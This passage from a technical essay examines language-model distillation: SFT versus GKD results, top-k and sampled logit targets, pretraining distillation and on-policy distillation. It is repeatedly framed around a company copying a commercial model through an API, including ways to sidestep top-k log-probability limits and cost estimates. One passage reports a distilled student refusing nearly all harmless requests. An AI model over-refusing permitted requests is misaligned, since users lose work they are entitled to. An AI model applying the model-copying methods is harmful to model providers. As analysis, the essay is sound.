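Distillation helped every student when training used up to 40,000 examples. With more examples, the two larger students gained almost nothing. Liu and colleagues describe the largest gain as up to 5 points, at 10,000 examples, but no average in their detailed results improves by more than 2.4 points.

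The near-zero average differences combine two opposite effects. GKD students scored higher than SFT students on IFEval in 25 of the 27 combinations of student and dataset size, and the 8-billion-parameter student was still ahead by almost 3 points at 150,000 examples. On BBH, however, GKD students scored lower in 16 of the 18 combinations with 80,000 examples or more. So distillation continued to change what the students were good at even after it had stopped raising their average. BBH scores also vary widely between dataset sizes. The 8-billion-parameter SFT student scored 38.0 with 20,000 examples and 31.7 with 40,000, so a half-point difference in the overall average means very little.

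For a copier, a comparison with the teacher's own text is more relevant than one with the dataset's responses. Liu and colleagues made it only for the full dataset. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the teacher and trained the 8-billion-parameter student on them by sequence-level distillation:

| Benchmark | SFT on the dataset's responses | GKD | Sequence-level distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
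| BBH | 43.42 | 42.93 | 42.22 |
| GPQA | 30.04 | 30.22 | 30.59 |
| IFEval | 69.50 | 68.95 | 63.59 |
| InFoBench | 80.25 | 80.33 | 81.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.65 | 35.16 | 34.64 |
| Average | 51.57 | 51.52 | 50.53 |

GKD beat text alone by one point on average, entirely because of IFEval, where it scored 68.95 against 63.59. That gap is large enough to matter to anyone who wants a model that follows precise instructions. On the other four benchmarks together, the student trained on text was ahead by a tenth of a point. The IFEval gain did not recur when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student and a 72-billion-parameter teacher. IFEval scores were 65.06 with GKD and 65.25 with text, and the text student was half a point ahead overall. Both distilled Qwen students did worse on average than plain SFT. The GKD student fell behind because of BBH, where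 it scored 19.71 against 29.89 for SFT, while the text student was behind on four of the five benchmarks.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the teacher's probabilities. Half of the GKD training data is text the student wrote, and the GKD students get additional training because they start from the finished SFT students. The SFT students learn from the dataset's answers rather than the teacher's. The sequence-level students train on five samples per prompt, which roughly approximate the teacher's distribution and also provide five times as many responses. Most of these differences should favour GKD over SFT, which makes the lack of an advantage at full size more convincing. The five samples favour sequence-level distillation, and someone copying a model who paid for only one response per prompt might do somewhat worse.

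Liu and colleagues attribute the fading benefit to the teacher and student having learned from the same data, which left the teacher with little to add. To test this, they replaced the teacher with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had trained on much broader data and with human feedback. With all 939,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter student's average score rose by about 4 points. They also compared the student's loss during training with that of a frozen copy. With the stronger teacher, the student's loss fell steadily further below the copy's, whereas with the original teacher it was often higher.

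A company that copies a leading commercial model is like the student with the stronger teacher, so this result shows that it has a lot to gain. The result doesn't show that the company needs the teacher's probabilities, because Liu and colleagues didn't train a student on the stronger teacher's text alone. That text might have been enough to produce the 4-point gain.

### Probabilities or more text

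A copier who can't get probabilities can buy more responses instead, so it helps to express the value of probabilities as an amount of text. In *Logits-Based Finetuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on the same mathematics solutions, none written by the student, with and without probabilities from a 70-billion-parameter teacher. To use the teacher's probabilities, they kept the top ones for every token in the solutions, added 1 to the probability of the token that appeared, and rescaled the result to sum to one.

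If k = 2 and the text in the cat example continues with "sofa", the target becomes 0.65 for "sofa" and 0.35 for "mat". The student, which gave "mat" 0.40, gets a downward push of 0.05 on that word rather than 0.40. The word in the text is always the most likely one in the target, so when the text is a correct solution, a confident mistake by the teacher can't make a different word the most likely.

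On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the student scored 54.1% with ordinary SFT and 56.1% when probabilities were added. With probabilities, it did better on half of the data than it did with SFT on all of it, and better on a quarter than with SFT on half. By this measure, adding probabilities helped slightly more than doubling the data, which matches the constant factor that theory predicts for students that generalize. Li and colleagues' headline gain of 7.28 points instead compares their final model, trained on 1.2 million examples, with the original Llama model, which had none of this training. The 3-billion-parameter version gained only 1 point on the same nine benchmarks.

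Even the doubling probably overstates what a copier loses without the teacher's probabilities. The solutions came from existing datasets, so only the students trained on probabilities learned anything from the 70-billion-parameter teacher. If the teacher had written the solutions, both groups of students would have learned from it.

Liu and colleagues also tested students with very little data, and there additional text mattered far more than probabilities. They chose three narrow tasks with about 1,000 training examples each. For every task they had the teacher model invent and answer 100,000 more. The results for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, show the largest effect:

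| Student | SFT | GKD | GKD on original and invented examples | SFT on invented examples, then GKD on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26.7 | 38.1 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| 3B | 64.3 | 68.7 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| 8B | 78.0 | 77.1 | 85.4 | 85.7 |

GKD on the original questions raised the smallest student's score by 11 points, and the invented questions added another 32. The largest student gained nothing from GKD but gained about 8 points from the invented questions.

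The last two columns come close to comparing soft targets with hard ones. In the first, the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every example. In the second, it learns the 100,000 invented examples from sampled answers and sees probabilities only for the original thousand or so. Every student did slightly better with the second method on all three tasks, even without probabilities for the invented examples. Liu and colleagues credit the order of training, which leaves the cleaner human examples until last, and they may be right.

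*A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (Calderon, Mukherjee et al., 2023) also found that earlier researchers had underused the teacher's text, usually generating only one response per labelled example by beam search. Sampling several responses to each prompt substantially improved the students, and so did adding prompts that had no human answer. A copier can do both through an ordinary API. The study's best method, however, combined such text with the teacher's probabilities. In half of the training steps, the student generated the response and was trained on the teacher's distribution for each next token.

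### How much depends on the loss

If the probabilities mattered a great deal, we would expect the way a student uses them to matter too, but the evidence on this is mixed. Liu and colleagues chose GKD because Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, had found no significant differences in performance between distillation methods for language models. GKD and sequence-level distillation also gave similar results on Liu and colleagues' own full dataset, which they took as further support.

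In *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences. They compared ten losses for distilling a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 0.1 billion, using the same teacher and data each time and no student-generated text. Forward KL, the standard soft loss, had the lowest average ROUGE-L, at 16.68. Reverse KL reached 18.88, and their own loss, which compares differences between logits rather than probabilities, reached 20.65. The teacher scored 22.99. A study that finds no benefit from probabilities may therefore have used an unsuitable loss, especially if the student is much smaller than the teacher.

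Logits give a developer more training options than text does, but some choices of loss can also fail badly. In another experiment, Kim, Shin and their co-authors trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 24.0% with forward KL and 25.8% with their own loss. With five other losses, the student solved no problems and often wrote long chains of reasoning that never reached an answer.

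They also counted how many of the teacher's probabilities exceeded 0.01. Over 16 sequences, only 0.0023% did. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so on average only about one token per position had a probability above 1%. If that is typical, the full distribution can add little at most positions in a response, which is consistent with the small gains in the experiments with large text datasets.

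A closer match to the teacher's distribution may also fail to improve the student. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that student image classifiers often agree poorly with their teachers even after training on soft targets. Adding artificial images to the training set raised the students' agreement with the teacher but lowered their accuracy on test images. Students the same size as their teacher can even outperform it while failing to match its distribution.

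But in the same experiments, higher fidelity improved the student's accuracy when the teacher was a large group of networks that clearly outperformed it. A company that copies a stronger model is in a similar position. Its student has knowledge to gain from the teacher, and matching the teacher more closely is one way to gain it.

### When teacher and student split text differently

In every experiment above that used probabilities, the teacher and student came from the same or closely related model families, such as Llama 3.1 and 3.2, so they shared a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Kim, Shin and their co-authors state that their method assumes this. A company that copies someone else's model will often have a student with a different vocabulary, and then it can't use the standard soft loss even if the API returns every logit.

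Suppose the teacher's vocabulary has "sofa" as a single token and the student's has only "so" and "fa". After "The cat slept on the", the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.244, but the student has no matching token to compare it with. The student's probability for "so" covers "sofa" and every other word that starts with that token. After this word, the two models are at different positions in their token sequences, so the fifth distribution from one may apply to a different place in the text than the fifth from the other.

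Text avoids the problem. Calderon and colleagues distilled GPT-4 into T5-small, which has a different tokenizer and a different architecture, without any human answers.

Researchers have also designed losses that work across vocabularies. The universal logit distillation loss ignores which token each probability belongs to. It sorts the teacher's probabilities from largest to smallest, does the same for the student's, fills the shorter list with zeros and adds up the absolute differences:

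$$L_{\text{sorted}} = \sum_i \left| p_{(i)} - q_{(i)} \right|$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the teacher's $i$-th largest probability and $q_{(i)}$ the student's. For the cat example, the sorted lists are 0.662, 0.244, 0.090, 0.004 and 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, which gives a loss of 0.524. A student could give "moon" 0.662 and "mat" 0.004 and still have a loss of zero, because the loss ignores which word gets which probability. Developers therefore combine the sorted loss with the ordinary hard loss on the text. The student learns which words to use from the text, and only how certain to be from the sorted probabilities. Sorting discards the information about specific wrong answers that Hinton's example of the BMW, the garbage truck and the carrot relied on.

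Approximate likelihood matching, a later method, keeps the link to particular words. It divides the text into stretches that begin and end at the same place under both tokenizers, then compares the probabilities the two models give each stretch. If the student gives "so" a probability of 0.30 and then gives "fa" 0.90, its probability for "sofa" is 0.27, which the loss compares with the teacher's 0.244. The method needs only the log-probability of each token that appears in the text. For someone copying a model into a student with a different tokenizer, an API that returns only those log-probabilities may be almost as useful as one that returns full distributions, because the probabilities of the other tokens are the hardest part to translate.

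## Small open models pretrained on teacher logits, and how few probabilities they need

Before any fine-tuning, a language model is pretrained to predict the next token in a huge corpus of web pages, code and other text. Several developers of small open models now use distillation at this stage too. The teacher computes its next-token distribution at every position in the student's corpus, without generating any text of its own. The student trains to match that distribution instead of the token that follows in the text.

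If the corpus contains "The cat slept on the sofa", the student's target for the last word is the teacher's whole distribution, with 0.662 for "mat" and 0.244 for "sofa". Both models then predict the next word with "sofa" in the context, even though the teacher gave "mat" a higher probability.

A teacher needs much less computation to score text than to write it, but scoring can still take more computation than training the student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) counts a training step as about three forward passes through the same model. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation per billion parameters for each token, training a 2-billion-parameter student takes 6 units per token, while scoring with a 30-billion-parameter teacher takes 30. Developers would like to score the text once and store the results, but full distributions take up an enormous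 amount of space, so they have a practical reason to find out how few probabilities a student needs. The answer also bears on how much an API reveals when it returns only the top k probabilities.

### What developers of small models report

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) has an early comparison. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model twice on 500 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, against 60.3 for the other. Google also measured perplexity for three smaller students of the same teacher:

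| Student | Ordinary pretraining | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

The training loss, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a drop of 0.01 nats lowers perplexity by about 1%. Distillation lowered the three students' loss by roughly 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13 nats, although these figures are uncertain because the perplexities were rounded to whole numbers. Google then distilled the released 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion. It trained the largest, 27-billion-parameter model from scratch.

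A year later Google distilled every size of the next generation, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 2 to 14 trillion tokens. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google sampled only 256 of the roughly 262,000 vocabulary entries at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and set the target probability of the rest to zero.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which Meta distilled a 30-billion-parameter open model from its much larger Muse Spark. Meta saved the 256 highest logits at each position during Muse Spark's own pretraining, which avoided a separate scoring pass. The student trained only to match these logits for the first 95% of its pretraining, then on the actual next tokens for the last 5%. Meta also didn't use the logits in a later phase with long documents and records of agents at work, because it considered the logits less reliable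 on such different text.

Other developers prune the teacher by removing layers or narrowing them, then use distillation to recover lost quality. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, using only forward KL, with no loss on the text's actual next tokens. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the same loss to a Polish model. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a chain of successively smaller models that starts from Mistral Small 3.1. These students get much of their knowledge from the teacher's parameters, which someone copying a model through an API never receives.

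A company with access to the teacher's parameters can also get around the storage problem. A model computes its logits by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed matrix. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sends the hidden states to the machines that train the student and rebuilds the full distribution there. For a model with Muse Glimmer's dimensions, this means sending 6,656 numbers per position instead of 202,048. An outsider would need both the hidden states and the matrix to do the same.

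### Controlled experiments find smaller gains

Measuring how much logits contribute to a model requires comparing it with one trained without them. In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.9-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens using logits from GLM-4-9B, an open model, and a second copy on the same text without the teacher. They then fine-tuned both on a further 10 billion tokens. The distilled student averaged 38.3 on eight benchmarks, and the other averaged 37.7. Nearly half of that gain came from GSM8K, where the distilled student scored 10.8 and the other scored 8.6.

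The gain of 0.6 points in the average could be partly chance, because it is not far above ordinary variation between runs. Peng and colleagues also trained one student with KL divergence and another with cross-entropy to the teacher's distribution. These losses have the same gradient, so they should produce the same student, yet the two students' scores differed by 0.9 points or more on six of the eight benchmarks. Better settings did help. When the teacher's distribution got 90% of the weight and the text's own tokens 10%, the average rose by 3.6% over ordinary pretraining, rather than 1.6%. Larger students generally gained more.

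*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* separates the effect of the teacher's quality. Its experiments pair a 1.7-billion-parameter student, trained on 50 billion tokens, with 24 teachers of four sizes and six amounts of training. For each pair, they select the mixture of teacher probabilities and ordinary targets that works best. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy over 15 benchmarks for half of the teachers:

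| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50 billion | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 300 billion | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

These are relative changes. The student without a teacher scored 40.1%, so the best result is worth less than two percentage points.

The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens is the same model as the student with a different random seed. It should be no better than the student would have been without distillation, but distilling from it still raised accuracy by 1.5% and lowered perplexity by 1.0%. Some of that gain may come from extra text, since the teacher was trained on a different random selection from the corpus. But in Xie and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the teacher and student trained on the same subset, and distillation still reached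 a given loss in fewer steps. So part of the benefit seems to come from using a distribution as the target, as the theory of noisy gradients predicts.

At 300 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter teacher helped less than the 1.7-billion one. Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern, known as the capacity gap, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, the student ended up further from it in KL divergence and eventually predicted text less well. The Gemma 3 team suspects that such findings come partly from settings in which a poor teacher helps by regularising the student, which discourages overfitting. A company that distils a frontier model into a small student has an especially wide gap between the two, so it can't assume that the teacher's full distribution is the best target.

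*Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of only 0.017 nats from ordinary distillation, for a 135-million-parameter student trained on 4.2 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. Google's comparison found a far larger gain, roughly 0.1 nats. The models and data differ too much to explain the gap with confidence. One possible reason is that Google's teacher was trained on much more text than its students, who would then have learned some of that text's content from it.

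Cai and colleagues then increased the gain by blending the input vectors of neighbouring tokens, two to a position, for the first 30% of training. They trained the student to match the teacher's predictions on the blended input. This lowered the loss by a further 0.025 nats, almost one and a half times the gain from distillation itself. With a 0.5-billion-parameter student, it lowered the loss by 0.020 nats and raised accuracy on seven tasks by about one point. The same blending without a teacher made the student worse, and softening the teacher's predictions on clean text lowered the loss by at most 0.003 nats.

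Noise reduction can't explain this result. In a variant that perturbed the teacher's input with random noise, averaging four of the teacher's predictions removed some of the noise from the target but helped less than using one. The benefit seems to come from the student learning how the teacher behaves on inputs outside the corpus. A customer of a text API can't submit blended vectors but can have the teacher generate text, which also takes the student beyond any existing corpus.

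### Ordinary pretraining catches up

If a company has enough text, even a free teacher stops being useful. Busbridge and colleagues fitted formulas for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ tokens. For ordinary pretraining, the formula is

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $E$ is the part of the text that no model can predict and the other symbols are fitted constants. For a distilled student, it becomes

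$$L_S = L_T + g \cdot \left(\frac{A'}{N^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's own loss on the text, and $g$ depends on how $L_T$ compares with the loss the student would reach without a teacher. With unlimited size and data, a student trained without a teacher would reach a loss of $E$, while a distilled student would reach $L_T$, which is higher. The distilled student improves faster at first but also learns the teacher's errors.

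Ordinary training catches up with distillation later for larger students. Until then, distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a company must train a teacher just to produce one student, it does better to use all its computation on the student.

This crossover applies to human text, from which a student can learn things the teacher got wrong. The student can't learn those things from text sampled from the teacher, so a copier who buys more and more of it also ends up with a student bound by the teacher's limits.

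### Two changes in one comparison

All the gains so far are over training on human text with hard targets, so they combine the effect of the teacher's knowledge with the effect of seeing a distribution. Training on the teacher's text already provides the teacher's knowledge, so Google's 7.4 points and Peng and colleagues' 0.6 don't directly measure what logits add to sampled text, and both probably overstate it.

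Some of Peng and colleagues' experiments come closer, because they keep the teacher and vary k, the number of its most probable tokens included in the student's target. With k = 1, the target is just the teacher's most probable token, and the student still did better than with ordinary pretraining. They found only limited differences between values of k, although k = 50 worked best. They suggest that the teacher's labels filter out noise in the corpus. They also note that Apple used k = 1 when it pretrained its AFM models.

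They also varied the temperature. At 0.05, "sofa" would get about two billionths of the probability in the cat example and "mat" nearly all the rest, so most targets are almost hard. The average gain over ordinary pretraining at that temperature was 1.6%, the same as at temperature 1. The best setting, 0.5, gave 2.7%. Given the variation between runs, it is probably safest to conclude that most of the benefit on these benchmarks came from the teacher's top predictions, and that the shape of its distribution added at most about a percent.

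These hard labels differ slightly from the ones a student gets from sampled text. Each is the teacher's most likely token, whereas a sampled token sometimes isn't, and the surrounding text was written by people, not the teacher. A student that learned the hard labels perfectly would put all its probability on one token and be badly overconfident. This hardly showed in the benchmark scores, perhaps because answering a question correctly doesn't require knowing how likely the other answers were.

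### Why the top k probabilities bias a student

Developers truncated the teacher's distributions to save storage. Peng and colleagues calculated that full distributions for their 100 billion tokens would fill 58.6 petabytes. At each position, they kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.95 and a maximum of 100 tokens. This cut storage to about 15 terabytes, or 150 bytes per position. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) gives the same reason for storing only the top k.

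The usual procedure rescales the stored probabilities so that they add up to one. With k = 2, the cat example changes as follows:

| Token | Teacher | Rescaled top-2 target | Push on a student that already matches the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.662 | 0.731 | +0.069 |
| sofa | 0.244 | 0.269 | +0.025 |
| floor | 0.090 | 0 | −0.090 |
| moon | 0.004 | 0 | −0.004 |

The last column shows the bias. Training would push a student that already matched the teacher's distribution away from it until the student never wrote "floor". More data doesn't fix this, because every position with this context gives the same wrong target.

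Rescaling moves all the omitted tokens' probability to the stored ones, so the total variation distance between the teacher's distribution and the rescaled targets equals the omitted probability, 0.094 in this case. Nie and colleagues measured an average omitted probability of 0.176 at k = 20, so a student that fitted the rescaled targets perfectly would be off by that much on average. The omitted probability is largest where the teacher is most uncertain, which is also where a distribution should be most useful.

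Training on actual next tokens for the last 5% of pretraining, as Meta did, remedies this. Real text sometimes continues with a token outside the top 256, so the student relearns that such tokens occur.

### Sampling removes the bias

Another remedy is to choose the stored tokens by lot. At each position, the developer draws $n$ tokens from the teacher's full distribution, with repeats allowed, and uses the share of draws as the target:

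$$\hat{p}(v) = \frac{\text{number of times } v \text{ came up}}{n}$$

If ten tokens are drawn from the teacher's distribution after "The cat slept on the", one position might give "mat" seven times, "sofa" twice and "floor" once, for targets of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. "Moon" would be drawn at about one in 23 such positions, and would then get a target of 0.1. Any one set of targets is slightly wrong, but each token's target equals its true probability on average. The average gradient is therefore the same as with full distributions, and is zero for a student that already matches the teacher.

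With $n = 1$ draw from the teacher, the target is an ordinary hard target. As $n$ grows, the target approaches the teacher's full distribution, so sampled text and logits are two ends of one scale. The variance due to sampling the target falls as $1/n$, so ten draws remove 90% of the single-draw variance and fifty remove 98%.

Other sources of noise remain even with the full distribution. In the earlier example based on Xie and colleagues' analysis, a student with one draw per position needed 4 times as many examples as one with full distributions. It would need 1.3 times as many with ten draws and 1.06 times as many with fifty. A few dozen draws should be enough for nearly any purpose, and there would be fewer different tokens to store than draws because likely tokens come up repeatedly.

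In pretraining experiments with students of 300 million to 3 billion parameters, students trained with this kind of sampling performed about as well as those trained on full distributions, and training took less than 10% longer than ordinary pretraining. Students trained on stored top-k probabilities did worse, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

Google's procedure for Gemma 3 uses sampling only to choose which tokens to keep. Each kept token is then weighted by its rescaled teacher probability instead of its share of the draws. This leaves some bias, since a rare token that is kept only half the time counts, on average, about half as much as it should. With 256 samples, the effect is presumably small.

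Sampling may also be unnecessary for a developer who cares only about benchmark scores. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports an early check that compared storing sampled tokens with storing the most likely ones, for students that learn from reasoning traces, and found no systematic difference on MMLU-Pro. Its sampling left out the weights that would have made the target unbiased, so this was not a fair test of the method above. But the result agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that k hardly matters. The bias seems to affect how well the student's probabilities match the teacher's much more than how many questions the student answers correctly.

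### What a top-k API gives an outsider

An API that returns the 5 or 20 likeliest tokens would seem to force the biased procedure on its customers, who can't choose which probabilities they receive. But the bias comes from rescaling, and a copier has no need to rescale. The returned log-probabilities reveal how much probability is missing, so the student can learn the total for all unlisted tokens as if they were a single token. With $r$ for the hidden remainder, the loss is

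$$L_k = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } k} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + r\log\frac{r}{1-\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } k} q(v)}$$

For the student in the cat example, this comes to 0.17 with k = 2, compared with 0.20 for the full KL divergence. The two listed words and the remainder therefore account for almost nine-tenths of the student's error. The student gets no information about how the teacher splits the remainder between "floor" and "moon", so it keeps whatever ratio it had between their probabilities.

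If the teacher also wrote the text, the copier can even recover how the leftover probability is split among the unlisted tokens, because the teacher sampled each token from its full distribution. The copier uses the returned probabilities for the listed tokens and, whenever the sampled token is not on the list, adds that token to the target with a weight of 1. In the example, "floor" is sampled 9% of the time, so its average weight is 0.09, the same as its probability. The average gradient again equals that of the full soft loss, and the only remaining noise comes from the 9.4% of draws that fall outside the list. This works if the provider samples at temperature 1 from the whole vocabulary and the student uses the same tokens as the teacher.

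A cap of 20 log-probabilities is therefore a weak defence against distillation. The student still gets accurate probabilities for the tokens that matter most, and it learns about the others from the text. For anyone who wants to use the pretraining method, it matters much more whether the API also scores text that the user supplies.

### The bill for scoring 500 billion tokens

To repeat Google's 2-billion-parameter experiment from outside, a copier would have to send the provider 500 billion tokens of text and get scores back. LLM Reference's *Muse Glimmer*, a page that lists prices for Meta's model, gives $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens through OpenRouter. Nobody needs to copy Muse Glimmer this way, because Meta has released its parameters, but the prices are a guide to what a small model costs. Suppose that a provider scored supplied text at its ordinary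 input price:

| Method | Tokens billed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 500 billion tokens of existing text | 500 billion input | $150,000 |
| Having the teacher write 500 billion tokens | 500 billion output | $550,000, plus prompts |
| Reading top-k lists one prefix at a time, in passages of 4,096 tokens | About 1,000 trillion input, 500 billion output | About $308 million |

The last row covers the workaround for an API that doesn't score supplied text, which is to send a separate request for each position. Each request includes all the text before that position, about 2,000 tokens on average. Even if every prefix qualified for the listed discount on repeated input, $0.04 per million tokens, the cost would be over $40 million. A provider can therefore make this method hundreds of times more expensive by refusing to score supplied text, even if its ordinary responses still include all the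 same log-probabilities.

The costs in the first two rows are proportional to the token price. Every extra dollar per million tokens adds $500,000, so using a frontier model as the teacher would cost millions. Scoring the 14 trillion tokens that Google used for its largest Gemma 3 model would cost $4.2 million even at $0.30 per million.

Storage is manageable as long as the copier keeps few probabilities. The following figures assume Muse Glimmer's vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, with 3 bytes to identify a token, 2 for a stored probability and 1 for a count:

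| Kept at each position | Bytes | Total for 500 billion positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, 4 bytes per logit | 808,192 | 404 petabytes |
| Top 256 | 1,280 | 640 terabytes |
| 50 sampled tokens | At most 200 | At most 100 terabytes |
| Top 20 | 100 | 50 terabytes |
| The text alone | 3 | 1.5 terabytes |

A copier with the budget to have the teacher score 500 billion tokens could instead have it write about 136 billion. Scoring covers more than three times as much text, which can be as varied as the web. Generated text is in the teacher's own words and can focus on the tasks the copier cares about.

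Most copiers don't have to choose between them, because they can start from an open model that someone else has pretrained. They still need the teacher's skill at particular kinds of work, but text that demonstrates it is cheap by comparison. At the same output price, a million responses of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,100.

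## Having the teacher score the student's own text

Text from the teacher is easy to get, but training on it doesn't prepare a student to continue its own text after a mistake. Each mistake takes the student further from its training text, which makes more mistakes likely. Thinking Machines calls this compounding error and considers it most serious in long responses.

Suppose the student leaves the teacher's path with probability 0.001 at each token and never returns. On average, about 5 tokens of a 100-token response and about 370 tokens of a 1,000-token response will be off the path. If the student could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1, growing only in proportion to length.

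The student needs feedback on text that contains its own mistakes in order to learn to recover from them. DAGGER, an imitation learning algorithm that Ross and colleagues published in 2010, has an expert show what it would do in the situations the learner reaches. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models by having the teacher score text that the student generates.

### How a score becomes a training step

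In Thinking Machines' recipe, the reward for each token the student generates is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. A reinforcement learning step makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, in proportion to the reward. The updated student generates new responses for the next step.

For example, the student might complete "The cat slept on the" with "moon all night":

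| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Student's log-probability | Teacher's log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 0.10 | 0.004 | −2.30 | −5.41 | −3.11 |
| all | 0.20 | 0.30 | −1.61 | −1.20 | +0.41 |
| night | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.22 | −0.05 | +0.17 |

Training makes "moon" much less likely and the other two words slightly more likely. The teacher scores "all night" given that the cat is already on the moon, so training penalizes the mistake only once, at "moon". Reinforcement learning that checks only whether the finished response is correct would give all three words the same reward.

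The reward depends on a single token at each position, but it can stand in for the whole distribution. Averaged over the student's draws, the reward for the first word is −0.33, which is the reverse KL divergence with its sign changed. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, show that the updates also average out to the gradient of reverse KL over the full vocabulary. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the average push on the logit of token $j$ is

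$$q_j\,(r_j - \bar r), \qquad r_j = \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}, \qquad \bar r = \sum_v q_v r_v$$

In the example this is +0.33 for "mat", +0.04 for "sofa", −0.09 for "floor" and −0.28 for "moon".

These updates are noisy at first, but the noise disappears as the student approaches the teacher. If the two distributions are identical, every token the student samples gets a reward of zero, so the student doesn't change. When training on sampled text, the updates are still noisy even if the student matches the teacher perfectly, so they keep changing the student.

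Thinking Machines saw this effect when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own responses. On average this training should change nothing, but the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. One token's log-probability at each position therefore adds information that text lacks. That information is also why, in Zhao and Zhu's lookup table, students that saw the sampled label's probability learned at a faster rate than students that saw only the label.

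Thinking Machines credits each token with only its own reward. Gu and colleagues' MiniLLM also adds the rewards of later tokens, which in the example would give "all" a reward of 0.58 instead of 0.41. Adding them takes account of an early word's effect on everything after it, but Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) prove in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that objectives of this kind favour words after which the student and teacher happen to agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose those words.

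They distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student with such an objective. On a set of harmless requests, the teacher refused 17.5% and the student refused nearly all. Refusals are formulaic, so the two models probably agreed on almost everything in them after the opening words. Students that received a separate reward for each token didn't have this problem.

### The Qwen3 and Thinking Machines results

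The best-known evidence for on-policy distillation comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on text from larger Qwen3 models. It then continued from that student in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and coding problems:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
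|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

AIME is a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, with 30 questions a year, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. On-policy distillation gave better results on every benchmark with a tenth of the GPU time. That figure excludes the GPU time needed to train the teacher, but someone copying another company's model doesn't have to train the teacher.

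The Qwen team also measured the share of questions that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning left this share at 90.0%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%. The team sees this as a sign that the teacher's logits expanded what the student could do. However, the increase is only one question out of 30, and the difference on AIME 2025 is also one question.

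Nobody continued training the same student on more text, so this experiment doesn't show how much the teacher's probabilities add beyond the teacher's text. The Qwen team also trained the student to match the teacher's logits, so the result doesn't show that one number per token is enough.

Thinking Machines at least partly addressed both points. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no post-training, on responses that QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the Qwen team, wrote to 400,000 prompts. The student then scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four student responses to each. For each token the student wrote, the teacher returned only that token's log-probability, not a top-k list or the full distribution.

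Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% with text alone would take about 2 million examples:

| Way to reach 70% | Teacher's computation (operations) | Student's computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on teacher-written text (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

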